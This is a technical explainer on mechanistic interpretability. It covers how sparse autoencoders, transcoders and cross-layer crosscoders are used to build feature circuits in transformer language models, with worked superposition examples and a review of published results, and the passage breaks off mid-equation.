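# Finding circuits in neural networks with sparse features shared across layers

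## Circuits, superposition and sparse features

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions. Training sets the numbers it multiplies by (its weights), and no programmer decides what any part is for. Researchers therefore look for circuits, which are small sets of parts and the connections between them that together produce one behaviour, such as completing an acronym or making a verb agree with its subject.

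Choosing the parts of a circuit has proved hard. In much recent work on large language models, researchers build circuits from sparse features, which they obtain by training a second network on the model's internal activity. They can train a separate set of features for each layer, or one set that many layers share.

### The transformer and its residual stream

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information from one token position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the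 two multiplications are the MLP's neurons.

Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. Each one adds its output to it. If $x^{\ell}$ is the vector at some position when it enters layer $\ell$, then

$$x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} = x^{\ell} + \text{Attention}^{\ell}, \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x^{\ell}_{\text{mid}}).$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running vector, the residual stream, as a communication channel between layers. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added so far. After the last layer, one more matrix converts it into a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and high scores mark likely next tokens.

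Each block only adds to the residual stream, so layer 20 can directly read whatever layer 3 wrote unless something in between cancels it. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### What counts as a circuit

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1 and treated a circuit as a subgraph of the network. The nodes are units that respond to something recognisable, and the edges are the weights between them. One of their examples is a neuron that detects cars. Its incoming weights favour windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

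*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines circuits in language models in a way that applies to everything below. Nodes are individual units of computation, and each edge has a number measuring the causal influence of one node on another. The same unit at two token positions counts as two nodes. Both nodes and edges may change from one input to the next.

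A circuit should let a researcher predict the result of changing the network. Olah and colleagues say that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. Researchers studying language models more often change activations, the values that units take on a given input. They set every node outside the circuit to its average value over a dataset and check that the behaviour survives. They then do the same to the nodes inside the circuit and check that the behaviour disappears, though a plausible-looking diagram can fail either check.

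### Why single neurons make poor nodes

Neurons are the obvious candidates for nodes because the network is already divided into them, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemanticity makes edges even harder to interpret than nodes. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations, which can't be distinguished from the weight alone.

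The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap. Three concepts in a two-dimensional space are enough to see how this can work. Give each concept a direction of length one, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

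The stored vector is the sum of the concepts' directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept. The reading for a concept is the dot product of the stored vector with that concept's direction (the sum of the products of matching entries). Any two different directions have a dot product of −1/2, so each active concept leaks into the readings of the other two. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, can remove the leak.

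| True strengths | Stored vector | Raw readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 2, −1, −1 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one concept is present, the readout recovers it exactly. When two are present, it picks the right concepts but at half their strength. When all three are present at equal strength, the stored vector is zero. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no readout method can then distinguish this case from one in which no concepts are present. The scheme is therefore useful only when concepts rarely coincide. If each one appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000.

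The two coordinates represent neurons in this example. The first changes with all three concepts and the second with two of them, so neither has one clear meaning.

Small networks, at least, do learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five artificial concepts into two dimensions and recover them. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it represented more of them, using overlapping directions. A version without the final ReLU never did this, however rare the concepts were.

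Superposition is not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues note that two concepts at right angles will each activate the same two neurons if their directions are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and still got polysemantic neurons. Their explanation is that a language model can predict text better if a neuron ambiguously represents several concepts than if it represents one and leaves the rest unrepresented. In that case there are no hidden directions to recover, whereas there are directions to find when the cause is superposition or directions at an angle to the neuron axes.

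### Sparse autoencoders

We knew the three directions in the example above, but in a trained model a researcher sees only the stored vectors and has to work out both the directions and the strengths. This is generally infeasible because it means recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one. It becomes feasible if almost all the strengths are zero on any given input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that exploits this. The researcher runs a large amount of text through the language model, whose weights stay fixed, and records the activation vector $x$ at one chosen place. The encoder turns each vector into a much longer list of numbers, one per feature:

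$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big).$$

The number $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector by adding up one direction $d_i$ per feature, each scaled by its activation:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Training adjusts both halves to make a single quantity small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

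The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures how much of the activation the features fail to capture. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature. The researcher sets $\lambda$ to balance the two. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features with nonzero activation on a token. A low L0 makes each token easier to explain but normally leaves a larger error.

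The full set of features is called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely. They chose these sizes before training, so the sizes don't show how many concepts the model contains. They also deliberately used a simple encoder, because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access.

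The penalty grows with the size of an activation, so training pushes activations below their proper values. Later designs avoid this by changing the activation function. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, which sets L0 directly. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, zeroes activations below it and leaves those above it unchanged.

Training optimizes the feature directions for faithful, sparse reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that the model computes with them. Testing that requires separate experiments.

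### Transcoders and the effect of one feature on another

An SAE describes the model's state at one place. A circuit also needs edges between features, and an edge from a feature before an MLP to a feature after it must account for all the MLP's nonlinear neurons.

Suppose one of those neurons outputs $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 2)$, where $p$ is the strength of a feature for Polish surnames and $q$ is the strength of some other feature. On a text where $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, the neuron is off, and a slightly larger $p$ changes nothing. On a text where $p = 1$ and $q = 3$, the neuron is on, and any increase in $p$ raises the output by the same amount. The surname feature is equally strong in both texts, but its measured effect is zero in the first and one in the second. A real MLP contains thousands of neurons, and an SAE feature usually involves many of them. A researcher can measure the effect on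 one input at a time, but that doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the connection holds on other inputs.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, got around the problem by changing the training target. A transcoder has an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity penalty just as an SAE does, but it takes the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output:

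$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - (W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}})\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

A transcoder is a wide, sparse replacement for the MLP, and the language model stays frozen while the transcoder trains. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each.

Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the edge between two features becomes simple arithmetic. Feature $i$ in an early layer adds its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by its activation $z_i$, to the residual stream. Feature $j$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder direction $e_j$. The stream is a sum, so the direct contribution of $i$ to the input of $j$ at the same token position is

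$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

If $d_i \cdot e_j = 0.4$, an activation of 3 contributes 1.2 and an activation of 5 contributes 2. The activation depends on the text, but the researcher can calculate the 0.4 from the weights without running the model. To find out whether English surnames also drive the later feature, the researcher compares the dot products for the two surname features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) say in *Circuit Tracing* that transcoder features "bridge over" the MLP's nonlinearity. The nonlinearity is now in the features' own thresholds, and any influence that passes through an intervening MLP appears as a path through that MLP's features.

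This arithmetic gives only a feature's share of the input to $j$, and $j$ fires only if its total input clears a threshold. Effects between token positions have the same simple form only if the researcher holds the attention pattern fixed, which leaves unexplained why the model attended where it did. The 0.4 is also a property of the transcoder, so it describes the model only as far as the transcoder imitates the MLP well.

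Studies disagree on how well it does so. Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoders at least as good as SAEs at matched sparsity on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, and in a blind comparison they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 for an SAE. Shi and colleagues cite the opposite result from Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, where transcoders did worse than SAEs across six layers. The stronger argument for transcoders is that they give simple edges between features.

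### How bad are neurons, really?

Two papers from 2026 make the case against neurons look weaker. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier comparisons had treated the MLP's output as "the neurons", but they used the values inside the MLP instead, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for scoring each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour, similar to the number of SAE features needed. However, agreement in template sentences is a narrow task, and a small circuit may still consist of neurons that represent other things in other contexts.

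Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features are copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies make up more than half of all feature activations. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but much harder over their full activation range. Transcoders were clearly better at capturing fine-grained concepts. For specific two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Learned features seem most useful for rare, specific concepts and in early layers, where few of them copy neurons.

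### One dictionary or many?

A transcoder replaces one MLP, and a large model has dozens of MLPs. The direct approach is to train a transcoder for every layer and then join their features into a circuit. But directions persist in the residual stream, so, as Shi and colleagues note, separate dictionaries can learn the same direction repeatedly. A single concept then appears in the circuit as several near-duplicate features, one per layer, which an analyst has to recognise and merge. This is a large task because, with the dictionaries that Ameisen and colleagues trained, about a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges.

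The alternative to a separate dictionary for each layer is to train one dictionary on many layers together, so that a single feature can act in several of them. Ameisen and colleagues did this and judged the simpler circuits worth the additional resources needed for training, though they wrote that per-layer transcoders, or even plain neurons, can give useful results.

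## Circuits built from a separate dictionary at each layer

Researchers first built feature circuits from dictionaries trained separately at each location in the network. They then worked out the connections between features, using gradients for SAEs and simple products of weights for transcoders. Both kinds of circuit can contain the same concept many times, and several groups have tried to remove the repeats while keeping the dictionaries simple.

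### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied Pythia-70M, a language model with six layers. They trained SAEs on every layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, with 32,768 features in each. An SAE never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so putting its reconstruction into the model would change the model's behaviour. They therefore kept the part that the SAE missed as an extra term:

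$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon.$$

The error term $\varepsilon$ is the activation minus its reconstruction, and it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance. The right-hand side equals the original activation exactly, so the output stays the same, but the computation now runs through features that a researcher can change one at a time.

The next step is to find the features that matter for a behaviour. Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers", and let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is". The effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first prompt but $a$ takes the value it has on the second:

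$$\text{effect}(a) = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}}).$$

Measuring this directly would take a separate run for each of more than half a million features. The slope of $m$ with respect to each node gives an estimate for all of them at once:

$$\text{effect}(a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}).$$

If a feature for plural subjects has an activation of 0 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, and the slope is 0.3, its estimated effect is 1.2. This assumes the slope is constant from 0 to 4. Marks and colleagues found that the estimate was too small in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they averaged the slope over ten points between the two activations.

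They kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, then scored the edges between them. An edge's score estimates how much of the upstream node's effect on $m$ passes through the downstream node. For edges between the residual streams of neighbouring layers, they subtracted the effect that passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between, which would otherwise be counted twice.

To score a circuit $C$, they ablated everything outside it, which here means fixing each outside node at its average value over the dataset. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that survives:

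$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result when every node is ablated. For completeness, they calculated the same score for everything except the circuit. A score near zero means that the circuit left nothing important out.

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Ablating a few of the circuit's nodes destroyed the behaviour, whereas doing so with neurons required ablating hundreds.

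These numbers depend on some generous choices. The circuits include error nodes, which are whole vectors that nobody can interpret, and removing the residual-stream error nodes severely damaged performance. Marks and colleagues also left the first two layers out of the test, because features there respond to particular words that the test sentences might not contain. The neuron baseline may have been too weak, since they counted any single coordinate of an activation vector as a neuron, even where no nonlinearity had acted on it. Arora and colleagues later found that circuits can be sparse in neurons too.

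The circuits were at least readable. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number forward to that point. The circuit diagram for these sentences had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it describes only a small part of what the model does.

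### Editing a classifier

Marks and colleagues also showed that the features in a circuit could be useful. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly in this training set, and the classifier learned to rely on it. They then found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier, looked at the texts on which each feature fires, and judged that 55 had nothing to do with profession. Removing those 55 gave the following results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

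| Classifier | Accuracy on profession (%) | Accuracy on gender (%) | Profession accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons removed | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how well the classifier's answers predict gender, so 50% is ideal. The researchers retrained the edited classifier on the same biased biographies, yet its results came close to those of a classifier trained on balanced data. The neuron version did worse even though the researchers used balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove.

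This is good evidence that people can recognise what the features represent, but it provides little evidence about the edges. The edit needs only a list of features, so it would work equally well if every edge in the circuit were wrong.

### Circuits from per-layer transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues built their circuits from the fixed transcoder weights described in the previous section. With these weights, feature $i$ contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ to a later feature $j$ at the same position.

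Attention heads add one more factor. A head copies information from an earlier position after multiplying it by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, and weights the copy by how strongly it attends to that position. If this attention weight is $\alpha$, the contribution through the head is

$$\alpha\, z_i\, (e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i).$$

The circuit-finding procedure works backwards from one feature. It calculates how much each earlier feature contributes to that feature, keeps the few largest contributors, and repeats the calculation for each of those. The remaining paths form the circuit.

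Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by trying to infer what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. For one of these features, number 355 in a late layer of GPT-2 small, they picked a prompt that activated it strongly and traced the circuit without looking at the words. To interpret the earliest features, they took the dot product of each one's encoder direction with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, which shows the tokens that activate it most directly.

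The current token's features indicated a semicolon. A feature one position earlier responded to years such as 1973 and 1967, another just before that responded to surnames, and one further back responded to an opening bracket. Before looking at the text, the researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons inside academic citations. The prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Hiding the text is useful because a researcher who already knows what a feature does can find support for it in almost any circuit. But the test covered only a handful of features in a small model, and first-layer features often reveal individual words. Dunefsky and colleagues ran some of their other cases under a stricter rule against using those features' activations.

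In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the attention outputs and token vectors. When attention patterns are held fixed, every edge between active features in the resulting graph is linear. The contributions that reach a chosen node from the start of the graph therefore add up to its activation, so a researcher can calculate, without running the model again, how much of that activation a smaller circuit explains.

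Their pruning method uses this property. It calculates contributions backwards from the output and drops weak nodes along the way, so that paths through dropped nodes don't make earlier nodes look important. On 20 prompts about which person received an object, this recovered more of the output than pruning at the end, for circuits of the same size. In one of their examples, a feature that is active inside square brackets gets its input from an opening-bracket feature, and a closing-bracket feature turns it off. Both influences pass mainly through a single attention head.

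### What researchers use now

Recent work combines the fixed feature-to-feature weights of transcoder circuits with the error nodes of sparse feature circuits. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* replaces every MLP with a transcoder plus the transcoder's error on the given prompt. It holds the attention patterns and normalisation denominators fixed, then calculates the direct effect of each node on every later one. The result is an attribution graph, which the open-source tool circuit-tracer builds and displays.

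Transcoders trained separately at each layer remain common in this work. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses them on Gemma-3-4b-it, a model that accepts images as well as text, and relies on human experts to turn each pruned graph into a circuit. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and, instead of relying on experts, trains a classifier to predict from the graph's structure whether the step is correct. A classifier can use a graph full of near-duplicate nodes, but a person has to sort them out before understanding the graph.

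### Three features, thirteen nodes

Training a separate dictionary at each layer does nothing to make the copies of a concept easy to find. Feature 812 at one layer has no special relation to feature 812 at the next, and the concept's direction may change between the two layers.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, illustrate the cost with a hypothetical model. Features 1 and 2 are present from layer $L$ onwards. The MLPs in layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them to form feature 3, for example by checking that both are active. All three are still present at layer $L+4$. SAEs trained on each layer's residual stream would find these nodes:

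| | $L$ | $L+1$ | $L+2$ | $L+3$ | $L+4$ | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 5 |
| Feature 2 | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | 5 |
| Feature 3 | | | ● | ● | ● | 3 |

That makes 13 nodes. Ten edges represent only a feature at one layer causing itself at the next, and another four represent features 1 and 2 producing feature 3 in each of the two MLPs. With an ideal shared dictionary, the circuit would have three nodes and two edges, from feature 1 to feature 3 and from feature 2 to feature 3.

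The example somewhat overstates the advantage of shared dictionaries, because it compares them with SAEs on the residual stream. A transcoder describes only what an MLP adds, and its output can reach any later layer directly. In the same hypothetical model, per-layer transcoders would need one node each for features 1 and 2, provided that no later MLP writes them again, and two for feature 3. The total would be four nodes, only one more than with a shared dictionary.

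Real MLPs may well write the same concept again, though. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that MLPs pass along many features with the same meaning but in a new direction, and a transcoder would have to represent each of these steps. A later section covers measurements of how many duplicates this creates in practice. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the three-node graph probably differs from what the model does, since it no longer shows that two MLPs took part in computing feature 3.

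### Matching features after training

The simplest fix is to keep the separate dictionaries and look afterwards for copies of the same feature at different layers. *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) does this for the residual-stream SAEs of Gemma 2 2B. It pairs every feature at one layer with exactly one feature at another, choosing the pairs that minimize the total squared difference between their weights. The method uses only the SAEs' weights, so it doesn't require running the model on any text.

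Differences in scale make features harder to match across layers, because vectors in the residual stream grow longer from layer to layer while the SAEs' decoder directions all have similar lengths. The activation thresholds in these SAEs grow along with the vectors, so Balagansky and colleagues multiplied each decoder direction by its feature's threshold and divided the encoder weights by the same number. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the weights comparable across layers, and it improved the matches.

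They then had a language model compare written descriptions of the paired features. It judged that almost none of the pairs in the early layers had the same meaning. The share rose after layer 10, and from there a feature's matches stayed similar in meaning for about five layers before the similarity faded. Part of the early failure may come from the dictionaries, because the average number of active features drops from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, then rises to 125 at layer 4. Choosing SAEs with more even sparsity gave better results.

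In a second test, they skipped a layer and used the matched features to predict its output. After layer 10, this reduced the model's performance only slightly. However, reusing the previous layer's reconstruction without matching worked equally well in later layers and better in early ones. The test therefore shows that neighbouring layers are similar, but not that the matched pairs are correct.

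A more basic flaw of one-to-one matching is that it gives a feature that first appears at layer 12 a counterpart at layer 11, where none exists. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) let several features share a match and allowed for features with no close match. They compared each residual-stream feature with the features of the previous residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, using the cosine similarity of their directions (1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles). A close match in the previous residual stream suggests that the feature was already there. If the only close match is in the attention or MLP output, that suggests the block created the feature.

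They also tested whether the matches were causal. Removing a feature's closest match switched the feature off much more often than removing a random choice from its five closest matches. This supports the links found by matching, but the test can't detect any that matching misses.

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, collected triples in which a feature of the residual stream and a feature of the next MLP's output together predict a feature of the following residual stream. They then removed the MLP feature and called the effect strong if the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations. Between layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M, the effect was strong in 38,125 triples. In 88.0% of these, neither source feature had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more with the target. With a threshold of 0.4, the same was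 true of 62.1%.

The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where the similarity test missed 53.6% at the 0.7 level, and Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples that ranked highest beforehand. Even so, similarity clearly can't identify a circuit's edges. This is unsurprising, since a feature for surnames and a feature for years can both drive a feature for citations without pointing in its direction. Matching can at best merge copies of one concept, so finding the interactions between different concepts still requires a causal method.

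### One autoencoder for every layer

A researcher can avoid matching features between layers by training one dictionary on all the layers. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) did this for the language model BERT in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, before SAEs became the usual tool. They pooled the vectors from all 12 layers and looked for a single set of directions, a few of which could be combined to rebuild any vector. They could then follow each direction through the model by its activation at each layer.

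One entry responded to the word "left". At the start of the model it was equally active for every meaning. By layer 2 it was more active for the verb, as in "he left the house", and by layer 4 its activation alone separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 96.5%. A BERT model trained specifically to label parts of speech scored 96.3%. Most entries rose and fell smoothly across the layers, as would be expected if they tracked persistent concepts.

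In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to more recent models. They trained one ordinary SAE on residual-stream vectors from every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. It reconstructed the vectors about as well as single-layer SAEs did, and training it took roughly as much compute as training one SAE per layer. They expected a feature to become active at some layer and stay active in all later layers.

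A typical feature was active at many different layers over 10 million tokens, but usually at only one layer on any one token. The variance in a feature's layer on a single token was only about 1% to 10% of its variance over all tokens. This shared dictionary therefore does little to shorten a circuit for a single prompt, which would still need several nodes for a concept that lasts several layers.

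### Why one direction per feature is too rigid

In both of these shared dictionaries, a feature has the same direction at every layer. Suppose a concept's direction in the model turns by 12 degrees per layer. After five layers it has turned by 60 degrees, and a feature that fitted it perfectly at the start now measures only cos 60° = 0.5 of its strength. Even with the best choice of activation, the feature leaves 75% of the concept's squared length unexplained. If the feature's threshold is above half the concept's strength, the feature doesn't fire.

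Training penalises the unexplained part, so the dictionary scores better with a second feature for the later direction. The concept then has two entries again, which is the duplication that sharing was supposed to remove. A single direction halfway between the two would still leave 25% unexplained at each end. Matching handles slow turning better, because directions at neighbouring layers have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but small matching errors add up over a long chain. Balagansky and colleagues found that chained matches became unreliable as the distance between layers increased.

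Lindsey and colleagues found this kind of drift when they let directions vary, but it probably doesn't fully explain Lawson and colleagues' result. If directions turned the same way on every token, each feature would be active mostly at one layer, but Lawson and colleagues' features were active at different layers on different tokens. They also tried to undo the turning with a tuned lens, a learned transformation that maps each layer's vectors into the form used by the last layer. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained the same. Much of the change between layers may be new information, which realignment can't remove.

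Lawson and colleagues had first tried a more flexible design. They joined the vectors from all layers into one long vector, which gives each feature a separate direction at every layer. They dropped this design because a feature then has only one activation for the whole model, so a researcher can't see the layer at which it appears. They also doubted that one set of features should describe both the early layers, which mainly represent the word itself, and the later ones, which represent its context. Lindsey and colleagues did use a flexible design, in which activity at two layers belongs to the same feature if it occurs on the same inputs, even when the directions differ.

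## Crosscoders: one dictionary for many layers

Lindsey and colleagues call this design a crosscoder. The concept in the earlier example, whose direction turns by 12 degrees per layer, needs only one entry in a crosscoder's dictionary, because the entry can hold a different direction for each layer.

Lindsey and colleagues published the crosscoder note in October 2024 and asked readers to treat it as preliminary, like results shown at a lab meeting. The note compares crosscoders with separate SAEs and explains why crosscoders might simplify circuits, but it leaves results on circuits for later.

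### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let $x^1, \dots, x^L$ be the residual stream at one token position, recorded at each of $L$ layers. The encoder multiplies each vector by a matrix belonging to that layer and adds up the results:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big).$$

This gives a single list of feature activations for the whole model. The sum comes before the ReLU, so weak evidence from several layers can add up and switch on a feature that no single layer would have activated. The decoder then rebuilds every layer from the same list, using that layer's own directions $d_i^{\ell}$:

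$$\hat{x}^{\ell} = b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\ell}.$$

Training makes this loss small:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|.$$

The first term sums the squared errors of all the layers. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer's activations before training so that every layer would count about equally. The second term is the sparsity penalty of an SAE, except that each activation is multiplied by the total length of its feature's directions. Without this factor, training could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

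Because a crosscoder feature has only one activation per token, its relative strength across layers is also fixed. If its direction is twice as long at layer 9 as at layer 5, it contributes twice as much at layer 9 on every token where it fires. Lawson and colleagues found features that were active at different layers on different tokens, which a single crosscoder feature can't represent. The dictionary would need one feature for texts where the concept appears in early layers and another for texts where it appears in late layers.

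### The cost of a shared feature

The penalty above adds up the lengths of a feature's directions. Another natural choice is to join the directions end to end into one long vector and use its length:

$$\sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\| \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \|d_i^{\ell}\|^2}.$$

If a feature has an activation of 3 and a direction of length 1 at each of four layers, its penalty, ignoring $\lambda$, is 3 × 4 = 12 with the summed lengths and 3 × 2 = 6 with the joint length. Four separate SAE features with the same activations and directions would have a total penalty of 12. One shared feature therefore gets the same penalty as the four separate features under the sum, but half that penalty under the joint length.

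Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. It makes the crosscoder's loss comparable with the total loss of separate SAEs, whereas the discount would make a crosscoder look better just because its features are spread out. The sum is also better at revealing features that belong to only some layers. The joint length produces fewer active features across the whole model for a given error. It is still used in newer designs that have no penalty and instead rank features to decide which ones stay active. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, ranks each feature by its activation multiplied by the joint length of all its decoder directions.

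The summed penalty can hide features. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models at once to find what differs between them, and in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the penalty can shrink a feature's direction in one model to zero even though the feature is present there. The same pressure acts on a direction at any layer where the feature is weak, so a crosscoder feature with no weight at layer 5 may still exist in the model at that layer. Minder and colleagues largely avoided the problem with BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations over a whole batch of tokens and doesn't penalise the lengths of directions.

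### Which layers a feature reads and writes

The crosscoder described so far is acausal, meaning that its features read from every layer and write to (help reconstruct) every layer. This is fine for describing a model's state but awkward for describing a circuit. An acausal feature's activation can depend on layer 15 even though the feature helps reconstruct layer 3. A graph that treated this feature as a cause of something at layer 4 would imply that layer 15 can influence layer 4.

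Causal versions avoid this by restricting where each feature reads:

| Version | Reads from | Writes to |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all layers | all layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | one layer | only what the model computes after the point of reading |

Weakly causal features still have to reconstruct the vector they read, as SAE features do, whereas strictly causal features only predict later activations, as transcoder features do. Later circuit studies adopted a strictly causal version called the cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream before one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. The meaning of "causal" varies slightly between papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls a crosscoder causal if it reads from any layers up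 to the current one.

SAEs and ordinary transcoders are the simplest members of the same family, with one place to read and one place to write.

Strictly causal crosscoders of this kind can't capture what attention does, because each feature reads at a single token position. Lindsey and colleagues listed several possible remedies, the simplest of which was to use the crosscoder only for the MLPs and take the attention pattern on each prompt as given.

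### Why a feature might belong to several layers

Persistence in the residual stream is one reason to expect features that span layers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest another, which is that several layers may compute one feature together. Leaving out attention, two MLPs in a row turn the stream $x$ into

$$x + \text{MLP}^1(x) + \text{MLP}^2\big(x + \text{MLP}^1(x)\big).$$

Suppose the neurons of the second MLP hardly react to what the first one has just written. The result is then close to

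$$x + \text{MLP}^1(x) + \text{MLP}^2(x),$$

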